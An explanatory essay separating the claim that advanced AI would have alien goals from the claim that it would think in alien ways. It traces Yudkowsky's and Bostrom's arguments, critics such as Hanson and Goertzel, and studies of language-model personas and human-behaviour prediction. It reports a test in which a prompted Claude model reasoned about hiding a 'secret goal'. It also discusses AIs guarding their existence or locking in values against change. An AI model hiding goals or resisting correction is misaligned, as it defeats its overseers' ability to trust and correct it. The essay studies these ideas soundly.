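# Alien goals and alien cognition in arguments about AI minds

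## Two claims about artificial minds

Since about 2000, writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have warned that a very capable AI would be an alien kind of mind. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who was then at Oxford. Their warning concerned both what such an AI would want and how it would think. A mind could have strange goals but think in ordinary ways, or the reverse, so an argument for one kind of strangeness may not support the other. This distinction began to matter in practice when companies started training AI systems on human writing. Those systems often sound like people working through a problem, and people who know the older warnings disagree about how reassuring that is.

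### The paperclip maximiser, told twice

The usual example is a machine whose only goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined it as a superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field. It resists any attempt to change its goal, and it turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom did not describe how it thinks, and the story is compatible with very different kinds of thinking.

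Suppose the machine deliberates like a conscientious factory manager. Production is slow because the factory is short of wire. The machine recalls that one supplier delivered late last spring, wonders whether the excuse was honest, compares a second supplier's prices with the cost of a rolling mill, changes its mind once, and buys the mill. It keeps notes in English, and a human manager could follow every step and catch an arithmetic error. The notes would seem odd only to a reader who kept asking why, because the machine wants the mill to make wire and the wire to make paperclips, but has no further purpose for the paperclips.

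Suppose instead that the machine has no notion of a supplier or an excuse. It holds long arrays of numbers that match no word in any language, and it scores billions of possible sequences of actions by how many paperclips each would yield. It outputs an order for the same rolling mill, along with two hundred other messages and purchases. Nobody can work out how these fit into the plan, not even an engineer with a complete record of the computation.

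The goal is the same in both tellings, but the thinking is different. Someone who cannot follow the searching machine's thinking can still say what outcome it is working toward. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) illustrates this with a visitor being driven through an unfamiliar city by a friend. The visitor cannot predict which way the friend will turn at any intersection, but confidently predicts that the car will arrive at the airport because the friend is trying to go there.

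One can identify a goal without mentioning thought. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described an adding machine that crawls about in a world of numbers. It adds 5 when it meets 62, 4 when it meets 63, and 2 when it meets 65. An observer would guess that its goal is 67 and predict that it will add 3 to 64. The sign of a goal, on this account, is that different actions in different circumstances all lead to one result. Yudkowsky also pointed out that a machine that works out the distance to 67 and a machine with a separate reflex for each number behave identically on all these numbers. They differ when they meet 61, where the reflex machine adds 8 because it has never acquired the right habit. How a system works inside can therefore bear on whether it has the goal it appears to have, and its behaviour in familiar situations may not settle the matter. The goal in the paperclip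 story is stipulated, but people have to work out what goal a real system has.

### What each claim covers

Paperclips are the machine's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. The wire and the rolling mill are instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it reach something else. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would make the machine give them up. If paperclips could be made from sawdust, it would stop seeking wire, but if nobody needed another paperclip, it would keep making them. People have both kinds of goal too. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) used the example of filing a tax return, which many people do to avoid trouble that would get in the way of the things they care about.

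The goal claim is that an advanced AI's final goals would be unlike human ones, and the cognition claim is that its reasoning, concepts and psychology would be unlike human ones. The machine that deliberates like a manager fits only the goal claim, while the machine that runs the unreadable search fits both. A machine that used the same kind of search to cure malaria would fit only the cognition claim.

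The goal claim concerns final goals because instrumental goals are a poor guide to how alien a mind is. Bostrom's paper sets out two theses that later arguments rely on heavily. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental goals, such as staying in existence. A paperclip maximiser that guards its power supply may look like an animal afraid of dying, even though it protects itself only so that it can make more paperclips.

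Emotions are hard to place under just one of the two claims. Anger narrows a person's attention and affects their judgement of other people, which belongs with the cognition claim. It can also make the person want the offender to suffer for its own sake, which is a final goal. An AI might have either the cognitive effects or the goal without the other.

In 2003, Bostrom made the two claims under separate headings. Artificial intellects "need not have humanlike motives", and the paperclip machine is an example. They also "may not have humanlike psyches": they might avoid some human errors and biases while making mistakes that "not even the most hapless human would make", and their inner life, if they had one, might be quite different from ours. Retellings have been less careful. *Frankenstein's paperclips*, a 2016 article in *The Economist* that the website Innovation Toronto reposted, took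 the paperclip scenario to show that AIs need not have human-like "motives or psyches". The scenario supports only the part about motives, since it is easy to describe a paperclip maximiser with a thoroughly human psyche. Bostrom's headings were also more modest than the goal claim and the cognition claim, because they concerned only what could exist. Predicting what advanced AI would be like requires a further argument about the AIs that people are likely to build.

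An AI's capability is a third matter, separate from both claims. Bostrom defined intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and either paperclip machine could have a great deal of that skill or very little. In chess, observers have confused capability with humanlike thinking. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts that the world champion Garry Kasparov said in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him. In 1996 an early version of IBM's computer Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against him, and Kasparov called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". He won that match and lost the next one a year later. Deep Blue found its moves by searching through enormous numbers of continuations with a fairly crude rule for scoring positions, and it had no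 feeling for chess. Kasparov seems to have assumed that a machine had to think like a grandmaster to play like one. It would have been just as wrong to infer from Deep Blue's play that it thought like a grandmaster.

### Anthropomorphism

Anthropomorphism means expecting something nonhuman to have human traits without a reason specific to that thing. Yudkowsky called it "the curse of futurists" in 2001 and traced it to evolution. Our ancestors met no intelligent beings except other humans, so the instincts people use to understand minds did not evolve to handle other kinds. For example, someone might predict that AIs will resent working without pay and take revenge. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* rejects that argument, although Yudkowsky and Soares agree with its conclusion that AI is dangerous. A machine can be highly intelligent without the neural circuitry behind human vengefulness,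 so anyone who expects it to be vengeful has to explain where that trait would come from.

People can make this mistake about either claim. In Bostrom's example, a person who complains that a vending machine is "taking a long time to think" about the hot chocolate credits the machine with human thought. A driver who says that the car didn't want to start credits it with a human motive.

The definition counts an expectation as a fallacy only if it is held "without a reason specific to that thing," and Bostrom allowed that there would be such a reason for some artificial minds. If engineers scanned a human brain and ran a faithful copy on a computer, the copy might inherit that person's motivations. Expecting them would then be no fallacy, although he warned that the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. The process that produces today's language models starts from an immense record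 of human writing, though the models are not copies of anyone's brain.

### How developers make a language model

Yudkowsky and Bostrom made their main arguments before anyone had built an artificial mind. Yudkowsky was writing on the subject by 2001 and Bostrom by 2003. The two theses followed in 2012 and the book *Superintelligence* in 2014, but the paper behind ChatGPT's design appeared only in 2017 (Quillette, 2024). In 2003 Bostrom had in mind a machine whose designers could give it an explicit top goal, and he feared, among other things, that well-meaning programmers would make a mistake in writing it. Developers do not write a top goal into a language model in that way.

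In pretraining, the first stage of training, a large neural network learns to predict how a piece of text continues. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this task teaches the network so much. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, the network needs something like the method of long multiplication, and to continue a story, it needs some grasp of the characters. In the paper's example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he has been quietly pursuing himself. The network continues the story by having David give her a lukewarm reference. That continuation makes sense only if the network keeps track of what David wants and what Linda does not know.

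Most of the text in pretraining is human writing. Anthropic says it trained its model Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, on public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which computers generate.

A base model is a network that has only been pretrained. It will continue a recipe, an argument on a web forum or a speech by Barack Obama in the appropriate voice. When the model produces such a voice consistently, the result is a persona, a character with its own manner, opinions and apparent aims. Developers can get a rough assistant from a base model by showing it examples of a helpful assistant in conversation (one early experiment used fourteen) and letting it continue the pattern. They get a much better one through post-training, in which they use further examples and rewards to reinforce helpful, accurate and thoughtful answers and discourage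 harmful ones. This is the assistant that the public talks to.

The result can be surprisingly human, sometimes in ways its makers did not intend. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion to the longer essay, describes how Claude once told the company's employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues attribute such lapses to the origin of the assistant persona, which the network assembles largely from people depicted in text. They think it makes sense to talk about the persona's beliefs and goals, as one does with a character in a novel, but find it much more doubtful to talk about the underlying network in the same way. The question of whether a language model has humanlike goals may therefore be about the persona or about the network. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network has any goals of its own.

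In a small test, Marks and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants. They wrote the opening of its private reasoning themselves, stopping just after a mention of its "secret goal". The model continued by naming the goal as making paperclips, then reasoned about how to hide it. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had given Claude such a goal. Making paperclips is a familiar goal for secretly hostile AIs in fiction, so a good text predictor would be likely to produce it here. The episode is therefore poor evidence of an alien goal, and it shows the risk of inferring any goal, alien or friendly, directly from what a model writes about itself.

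Not every capable AI starts from human text. Marks and colleagues point to networks that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human games. Evidence from language models about the two claims may not apply to an AI trained that way.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from the human work they are pretrained on. He used this to argue against the older picture of an AI pursuing a single narrow goal, though he still expects trouble, partly because a humanlike personality can be paranoid or violent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was more guarded in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He argued that an AI which acquires concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training is more likely to end up with motives built around them, but that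 a system can know what honesty means without caring about it. He also thought it quite plausible that the motives of current models would prove very strange if we understood them properly. Amodei and Carlsmith agree that language models have absorbed a great deal from humans, but it remains disputed whether humanlike thinking in a model counts against the goal claim, the cognition claim, both or neither.

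## How early AI-risk writers argued for each claim

The older warnings come mostly from a few texts that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published between 2001 and 2014. These texts contain arguments for both claims, sometimes within one paragraph. Many of the arguments are about human minds or the range of possible minds, and far fewer are about what AI developers would build.

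### Retaliation and selfishness as evolved traits

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if somebody punched an AI in the nose. A person's adrenaline rises and their fists clench before they think. A young AI would have no such reflex. It might notice that a fist had hit its nose and conclude that it should stand somewhere else next time. A slightly more experienced AI might ask the attacker whether the punch was necessary for some reason, and whether it should punch itself in the nose every so often. If it learned that the attacker just wanted to hurt it, it might ask the attacker to change that goal.

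To come up with the idea of hitting back, the AI would have to work out that the human meant to do harm and was aiming the harm at the AI. Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty of the second discovery with an AI traffic controller that needs 512 gigabytes of memory to model congestion, and a vandal who removes one of them. The AI would notice a conflict with one of its subgoals. But it would have no special reason to divide the world into "me" and "not me", so it would not guess that the vandal hated the AI itself and not just its memory chips. Chess might teach it the idea of an opponent, but it would still need to learn that people attack less often when they expect the victim to hit back, and to weigh that benefit against onlookers shouting for its destruction.

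So far the story illustrates the cognition claim, because the AI lacks concepts of self, enemy and insult that people acquire without effort. Yudkowsky's explanation of the missing reflex introduces the goal claim. Human retaliation is a complex functional adaptation, meaning a mechanism with many interlocking parts that natural selection assembled over a long time. He wrote that such mechanisms do not appear in source code by themselves. An AI might therefore retaliate as a means to something else, but it would not want retaliation for its own sake.

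Yudkowsky wrote out the argument as a dialogue with "Somebody", who keeps replying that if retaliation is useful, the AI will give itself the instinct for efficiency. His answer uses a difference in cognition to support a conclusion about goals. Neurons work at about 200 steps a second, so a brain has no time to reason about whether to throw a punch and needs the response ready in advance. A computer running at two billion steps a second can work out the case for retaliating afresh each time. He guessed that an instinct would make it between 0.01 and 1 per cent faster, but would also make it retaliate when this damaged its other goals. An AI that judged the change by its existing goals would therefore reject it. This explains why an AI without a human motive would not choose to acquire one, but it does not show that the AI lacks the motive to begin with. For that, Yudkowsky relied on the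 point about source code, which is most convincing for a program that people write line by line.

The AI Yudkowsky had in mind would have read large archives of the internet, including thousands or even millions of hints that humans punch back when attacked. In a footnote, he allowed that "a fairly stupid AI" might retrieve this response from its memories of human literature. He thought such an AI would be dangerously insensitive to context, and might instead try to strangle the attacker, or burst into tears and complain that the attacker no longer loved it. The footnote anticipates how language models borrow human behaviour from text. Claude's offer to deliver snacks in a navy blazer is a mild example. But an AI that cries because characters in novels cry need not think like a crying person or want what that person wants.

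The chapter then treats selfishness in the same way. Evolution worked mainly on individuals, so human goals are centred on the person who has them. Yudkowsky imagined pointing at a young AI and saying "Look at that!", and the AI turning to look behind itself and asking "Where?" A "Friendly AI", his term for one with goals that are good for people, might care a great deal about the humans nearby and be baffled by a question about its own welfare. He wrote that the absence of such built-in drives was one of the only reasons friendliness was possible at all. The same absence could also be dangerous. In another footnote, a traffic controller starts running over pedestrians to speed up the traffic. It has nothing against them, but the idea that running them over is bad has never occurred to it.

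### Why people misjudge other minds

Yudkowsky (2006) argued that all humans "run the same engine under our hoods" in a draft of "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter published in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008. He reasoned that a complicated mechanism has to evolve piece by piece, with each new part building on parts that almost every member of the species already has. If an adaptation needed ten genes, and half the species carried each one independently of the others, only about 1 in 1,024 animals would have all ten. Natural selection can do little with a mechanism that works in so few animals. People in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions.

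The mental machinery humans inherit produces both motives and ways of thinking, so the argument applies equally to alien goals and alien cognition. Because people share this machinery, they can usually predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, but this method may fail for a mind with a different history. The argument does not establish what an AI would have instead, and a machine could acquire something like the human machinery by a route other than ancestry.

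Yudkowsky then gave two examples of people misjudging nonhuman minds. The first was a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil. Their subjects firmly believed that God could be in more than one place and attend to many events at once. The subjects then read stories in which, for example, God saves people from drowning, and they answered questions about the stories or retold them. In their answers and retellings, they described God as being in one place and doing one thing after another. A separate group read otherwise identical stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. This group made the same mistake, though significantly less than the first group.

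The readers added a human kind of attention to the stories, so the experiment concerns the cognition claim. It did not test whether they gave Uncomp human motives. The results are also evidence about people's habits of imagination, and those habits would produce the same retellings even if a real Uncomp handled its tasks one at a time.

The other example concerns goals. Covers of old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had probably never asked why a giant insect would desire a human woman. He treated her attractiveness as independent of who was looking. Yudkowsky also imagined the artist replying that the creature, once it had met some women, would realise that soft skin is nicer than an exoskeleton and, if its technology were good enough, re-engineer itself to prefer soft skin. But a creature that likes exoskeletons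 has no reason to want that change. It could reason exactly as the artist does and keep its own taste, so the example supports the claim about alien goals without relying on the claim about alien cognition.

### The space of possible minds

A more ambitious argument compares human minds with all the minds that could exist. In his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky described a map of mind design space, the set of all possible minds, with every human inside a tiny circle in one corner. He wrote that two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia, and concluded that the size of the space "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning". Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014) starts from a 1984 paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman, "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds".

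Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, illustrated how many minds are possible by considering those that can be specified in a trillion bits or less, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. Each added bit doubles the number of possible descriptions, so a trillion bits allow two to the trillionth power of them, a number with about 300 billion digits. A claim that all these minds have some property has that many chances to be false, since one exception refutes it, and a claim that at least one of them has the property has equally many chances to be true. Yudkowsky concluded that one should resist saying either that all minds do something or that no minds do.

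This is good advice, but the "chances" are not independent the way coin tosses are. If a generalisation follows from logic or physics, adding more minds does not weaken it. For instance, no mind on the list starts out with two trillion random digits in its memory, because they would not fit into its description. The risk writers also needed a broad generalisation, the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom carefully worded it as a claim about what "many intelligent agents" are likely to pursue.

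The argument works for any property, whether a final goal, a style of reasoning or a sense of humour. The trillion bits therefore support equally the possibility of alien goals, alien cognition, a mind that adores people, and a mind that thinks just like an ordinary person. The count doesn't make any of these more likely than another.

A prediction about AI needs a probability for each design, and a count of designs gives one only if every design is equally likely. Most processes that make things favor some results over others. Nearly all possible sequences of a million letters are gibberish, but readers don't expect a new novel to be gibberish, because a novelist wrote it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post raised a similar doubt, asking whether human origins could produce all possible artificial intelligences. Another commenter, Phil Goetz, agreed that the space of possible designs was very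 large but objected to the petunia comparison. Yudkowsky had supported it by pointing out that animals and plants share a molecular machine, ATP synthase, which has hardly changed in two billion years. Goetz answered that life is built from the same few Lego bricks, which can be put together in many different ways. He suggested that, by the same logic, *Hamlet* and a restaurant menu would be closely related because both use the word "the".

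Yudkowsky understood the limits of counting possibilities when he wrote about machine learning. In *Magical Categories*, another of his 2008 posts, he criticised a proposal to train machines to recognise happiness in human faces and voices and then build the result into later machines as their values. A grid of 65,536 black-or-white dots can show 2<sup>65536</sup> different images, and the number of ways to sort those images into two groups is 2 raised to that number. A learner that relied on elimination alone would have to see every possible image before it could settle on one way of sorting them. A learner's conclusions from a realistic number of examples therefore depend almost entirely on its inductive bias, the built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. Likewise, the number of possible minds does not determine which ones come to exist, so a forecaster has to study what does.

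Yudkowsky's chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* makes a similar point about engineering. No general method can tell what an arbitrary program will do, even whether it multiplies two numbers correctly. Engineers can still make chips that multiply, because they choose designs they understand. Likewise, he wrote, civil engineers need only design one bridge that will carry 30-ton vehicles, not determine whether an arbitrary structure would. He feared that AI developers would instead accumulate algorithms that performed well without anyone deeply understanding the whole. Because that fear is about how developers work, it would be just as serious if mind design space were small.

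Yudkowsky came closest to using the space of possible minds as a source of probabilities in a late 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). He described an interviewer asking an Australian man about his odds in a new lottery. "Fifty–fifty," the man said, since either he would win or he wouldn't. The man treated winning and losing as equally likely, although only one combination of balls would win and millions would lose. Yudkowsky called "you won't win" an antiprediction, a statement that sounds like a bold forecast but comes from spreading one's expectations evenly over all the possibilities. He thought "If we meet aliens, they won't have a sense of humor" was another.

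The lottery example works because the lottery machine makes every combination equally likely, but minds don't come from such a process. Bostrom reasoned about aliens differently in 2012, by asking how they would have come about. Since they would have evolved, he thought it would not be very surprising if they cared about food, injury and offspring, and a social species might even resent free-riders or worry about its reputation. Humour may be too peculiar a trait to expect in an alien, but to find out we would need to ask what humour is for and how it arose. Likewise, an estimate of an AI's traits depends on how people make the AI.

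### AIs as human products

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who once held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), criticized the risk writers' arguments for years. In a 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he attacked what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who built an advanced AI without a proof of its safety would very probably cause human extinction. He had found no clear statement of the argument, so he reconstructed one. Its first premise was that a mind chosen at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans. Goertzel thought this reasonably plausible, though he was not convinced. He objected that the institute had shown only that something frightening was possible, not that it was likely.

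Goertzel (2015) was blunter in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that "an artificial mind engineered and taught by humans is not random", and that its descendants would not be random either. He argued that real AIs would start from the systems that people create, use and teach, and that later experience would shape them further. He had little patience with arguments about what could happen "in principle", remarking that the laws of thermodynamics allow, in principle, a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken.

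Goertzel was right about the inference, but his objection does not establish that AIs will have human goals, since a process can be far from random and still consistently produce goals unlike ours. He partly agreed that a superintelligent machine would most likely end up with goals that had little to do with human values, and disagreed with Yudkowsky and Bostrom mainly about whether this would cause human extinction. He also found Bostrom too anthropomorphic, and compared the expectation that superintelligences would seek survival and resources to a dog expecting all future super-dogs to live for sex, meat and running around in fields.

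Hanson argued from economics and history. He observed that standard economic models are so simple that economists usually cannot tell whether the agents in them are humans or AIs. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he described the human heritage as an accumulation of "content" from cells, brains, farming and industry, which carries values as well as techniques. He expected people to copy human brains into computers first, and perhaps later to make AIs "by transferring mind content to new mind architectures". If so, an AI could think in an unfamiliar way and still have goals inherited from humans.

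Hanson expected values to keep changing even in minds descended from humans. His example was a population of copied minds who are only mildly upset at dying because many other recent copies of them are still alive, which did not seem terrible to him. Yudkowsky asked whether there was any change in values that Hanson would refuse to accept, since one would naively expect a future in which few agents share your values to contain very little that you value. They disagreed about both how strange future goals would be and how much the strangeness mattered.

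Hanson was also unpersuaded by the vast range of possible minds. When Yudkowsky wrote that most possible intelligences lie far outside the small region that humans occupy, Hanson replied that he felt like the woman in a Monty Python sketch who gives up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. They were arguing at the time about how quickly an AI could improve itself, but the reply applies equally well to arguments about goals. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith later reconstructed Hanson's wider complaint that people who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans because they mistakenly think AIs are more likely to commit murder and to pursue worthless ends.

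Near the end of the debate, Yudkowsky briefly gave a better argument than the size of the space. In what he called the default case, researchers with only shallow insight build an AI that can improve itself. The AI changes itself haphazardly, and some of the changes that make it more capable also shift its values. Eventually it becomes capable enough to protect its values from further change, and it keeps whatever values it has at that point. Every step is open to dispute, but this is the right sort of argument for a prediction because it describes a process and gives a reason the process would go wrong. It supports only the claim about goals, since the AI it describes could still think in a thoroughly human way.

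### From alien minds to alien motives

Bostrom's 2012 paper opens by comparing the philosopher Hannah Arendt with Benny Hill, a British television comedian. Their personalities seem vastly different, but if their brains lay side by side, one might be unable to tell which was whose. A microscope would show the same layers of cortex and the same types of neuron. The two are close neighbours in the space of all possible minds. A page later, after quoting Yudkowsky on the bug-eyed monster, Bostrom wrote that an AI could be far less human in its motivations than a space alien. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

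Bostrom used his discussion of brains to show how narrow the range of human minds is. He argued separately, through the orthogonality thesis, that motives could vary freely, and did not claim that a machine must want something inhuman because it lacks a human cortex. In a footnote he added that the thesis is about what is logically possible, not how easy it would be to give a superintelligence a particular goal. He did make one claim about what people could build, that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal such as counting sand than one with humanlike values. That is plausible when programmers have to write the goal down, but it is a weaker guide to language models, whose developers do not write their goals down.

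Bostrom made his exception for copied human brains in the same paper, and the philosopher David Chalmers had made a similar one in 2010. According to a summary of his paper, *David Chalmers' "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis"*, he thought that an AI built by extending human brain emulation would at least begin with something like our values. So when these writers knew where a mind would come from, they reasoned from its origin rather than from the size of mind design space.

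The two claims appear closest together in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in a passage on page 35 that Milan quotes in the blog post *General artificial intelligences will be aliens*. Bostrom wrote that most AIs would probably be "extremely alien". He started with cognition, writing that people should expect AIs to have very different architectures from biological intelligences and, in their early stages, different strengths and weaknesses. In the next sentence, which begins with "Furthermore", he added that the goals of AIs "could diverge radically" from human goals.

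Bostrom added the second claim with "Furthermore", without deriving it from the first, and he was less sure of it. He wrote that "we should expect" the unfamiliar architecture, but only that the goals "could" diverge. He also argued separately for the claim about goals, saying that love, hate and pride are complex adaptations that would take "deliberate expensive effort" to recreate in a machine. This is Yudkowsky's point about pizzas and palm trees, with the added claim that the work would be expensive. Milan's title drops both "likely" and "could" and does not distinguish minds from goals, which suggests how such a passage changes as it circulates.

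MIRI, by contrast, did derive alien goals from alien minds. Its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, current as of 2013, addresses the motivations of a superintelligent machine. It says that human minds are a tiny dot in the space of possible mind designs, and that "very different kinds of minds are unlikely to share" the complex motivations of humans and other mammals. It makes an exception only for the emulation of a whole human brain. The text goes back to a *Singularity FAQ* that had been announced online. Readers who commented on the announcement suggested many corrections, even to spelling, but none of them questioned this inference.

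Whether the inference works depends on what makes two minds different in kind. If different motives are enough, the sentence is almost a tautology. If the difference lies in architecture, the inference needs the further premise that mammalian motives depend on machinery that other architectures would lack. Yudkowsky had argued for something like that premise in 2001, but the FAQ's answer omits it, so a reader may well conclude that any mind that thinks differently must want different things.

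Another answer in the FAQ makes a stronger case for unpredictable goals. Many ways of making an AI, including neural networks and reinforcement learning, provide no "slot" in which a developer could place a goal. The AI would end up with some goal as it improved itself, but it might be very hard to predict which one. This argument does not depend on how the AI thinks. MIRI included whole brain emulation among these methods, though its earlier answer had treated emulations as the exception.

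Critics can fairly say that MIRI's FAQ and some retellings conflated the claims about alien goals and alien cognition. This criticism is much weaker against Bostrom, who separated the claims in 2003 and gave them different degrees of confidence in 2014. Yudkowsky often moved from one claim to the other without saying so, but he usually had an argument connecting them. Both relied heavily on the idea that human traits have a history and that a machine will have them only if something puts them there. We cannot use that idea to predict what a machine will be like until we know what goes into it. Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing, which could give them human ways of thinking without giving them human goals.

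## What makes thinking humanlike, and how far language models fit

The cognition claim covers several kinds of likeness, and a mind can have some without the others. It may behave like a human mind on tasks, including in its mistakes. It may use human concepts or follow the steps of human reasoning. It may also have emotions and other psychological states like ours, or a similar physical make-up. A faithful computer copy of a person's brain would match that person in everything except physical make-up. A pocket calculator gives the same totals as a careful clerk but doesn't make the clerk's mistakes or resemble the clerk in any other way.

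The neuroscientist David Marr offered a way to sort these likenesses in his book *Vision* (1982), which describes three levels at which one can explain anything that processes information. The computational level concerns what the system works out and why. The algorithmic level concerns how it represents the information and what steps it takes. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the steps. One of his examples was a cash register, which adds up prices. It might do this with decimal digits, adding from the right and carrying, or with binary numbers, and it might be built from metal wheels or transistors. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as a cash register, although they share no physical parts.

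Behaviour on tasks belongs mostly to Marr's computational level, concepts and reasoning steps to the algorithmic level, and physical make-up to the implementation level. Emotions don't fit neatly into any one level, since fear changes what a person tries to do, how they reason and how fast their heart beats.

Deep Blue shows that a match at one level implies little about the others. Kasparov wrote that he might have offered its pawn sacrifice himself, because his instincts told him that White could probably win the material back against so many loose pawns, while the machine had only its search. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* points out that suddenly losing all passion for the game would cripple a rising human player, but Deep Blue never needed any.

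The difference did show in Deep Blue's weaknesses. Kasparov won the 1996 match partly by denying the machine anything concrete to calculate toward, such as material to win or a king to attack. Without such a target, he wrote, it "drifts planlessly". Players who think in very different ways will often find the same strong move, because it is strong for anybody. Their mistakes reveal more about how they think, because there are many more ways to go wrong. Today's best chess programs are much stronger than Deep Blue. They combine search with a neural network that judges positions at a glance, which is somewhat closer to what Kasparov did.

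### Predicting what people do

A good test of humanlike behaviour should therefore include human errors. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, built such a test from hundreds of psychology experiments. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants. Each entry is a transcript of one person's whole session, including the instructions, everything the person saw and everything they did. In one experiment, participants decide whether a string of letters is an English word. One participant correctly rejected "bunkpunk" but also rejected "seaplane". To predict this person well, a model should usually give the right answer the higher probability, but also give some probability to a mistake.

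The researchers fed the transcripts to language models and recorded the probability, *p*, that each model gave to what the person did next. The score for a response is −ln *p*, and lower is better. A model that gave the response a probability of 0.9 scores about 0.1, and one that gave it 0.1 scores about 2.3. Qwen2.5-72B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, had the best average, 1.557, which is roughly what a model would score by giving every human response a 21 per cent chance.

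Binz and colleagues then compared base models with their post-trained versions in three families, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3, and found that post-training made the models worse at predicting people. They measured each difference with Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. The average drop was 0.11 for instruction tuning (which teaches a model to follow requests), 0.14 for training in step-by-step reasoning, and 0.07 for training to handle images. These are all below 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small, but the base model predicted people better in almost every direct comparison.

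People's responses are noisy, and post-trained models tend to make more definite predictions, so these models might score badly even when they correctly guess the most likely response. The researchers checked this by counting how often each model's top choice matched the person's. Post-trained models did worse on that measure too, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

The gap has grown with newer models. For instruction-tuned models it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same generations, the base models got better at predicting people. Pretraining seems to capture human behaviour more and more accurately, while post-training removes a growing share of what it captured.

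The losses were largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human rules of thumb and biases from text, and that reasoning training then replaces them with correct answers. This fits earlier studies they cite, in which humanlike biases appeared in early language models and faded in later ones. If the explanation is right, the change is not especially alien, because a person who takes a logic course also becomes less like the average participant in a reasoning experiment.

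Post-training can also increase the likeness. Centaur, a language model further trained on an earlier collection of psychology experiments, predicted people better than before that training, even on new tasks, with an average gain of 0.28, about twice the loss from reasoning training. Telling a model the participant's age, nationality, education or diagnosis made almost no difference, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. The models had learned how people in general behave, but facts about a particular person did little to improve their predictions.

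All these scores measure how well a model predicts people, which is different from thinking like them. A teacher can predict the mistakes her pupils will make in long division without making them herself. The results are good evidence that language models have learned a lot about human behaviour, errors included, but they cannot show that the models reach their predictions the way a person would.

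### Why unrelated minds might share concepts

Even a mind that had learned nothing from humans might have some human concepts. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued this in a 1985 essay on communicating with aliens. He reasoned that every intelligence has limited time, space and materials, so it will need economical ways to represent objects, causes and goals. He also thought that some ideas are far simpler than any others that do the same job, so different minds would keep finding them. He and a colleague had once run thousands of the simplest possible computing machines. Most halted or repeated themselves for ever, and the few that did something interesting behaved as though they were counting. Minsky expected aliens to have arithmetic that we would recognise.

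The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021, extends this idea to ordinary things. A room contains an astronomical number of air molecules, but the air's temperature and pressure capture almost everything about them that matters at the far end of the building. Wentworth proposed that most of the physical world can be summarized this way, and that many kinds of learner would settle on the same compact summaries. "Tree" would then be a useful concept for almost anything that has to deal with trees. The hypothesis is less convincing for concepts that depend on human interests, such as rudeness.

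Neural networks provide a partial test. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called the input's representation. The individual numbers in two networks don't correspond, so researchers compare how the inputs are arranged, checking for instance whether pictures of dogs lie near pictures of wolves in both. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that models converge on one shared statistical picture of the world as they become more capable, even when they differ in design or when one learns from images and another from text.

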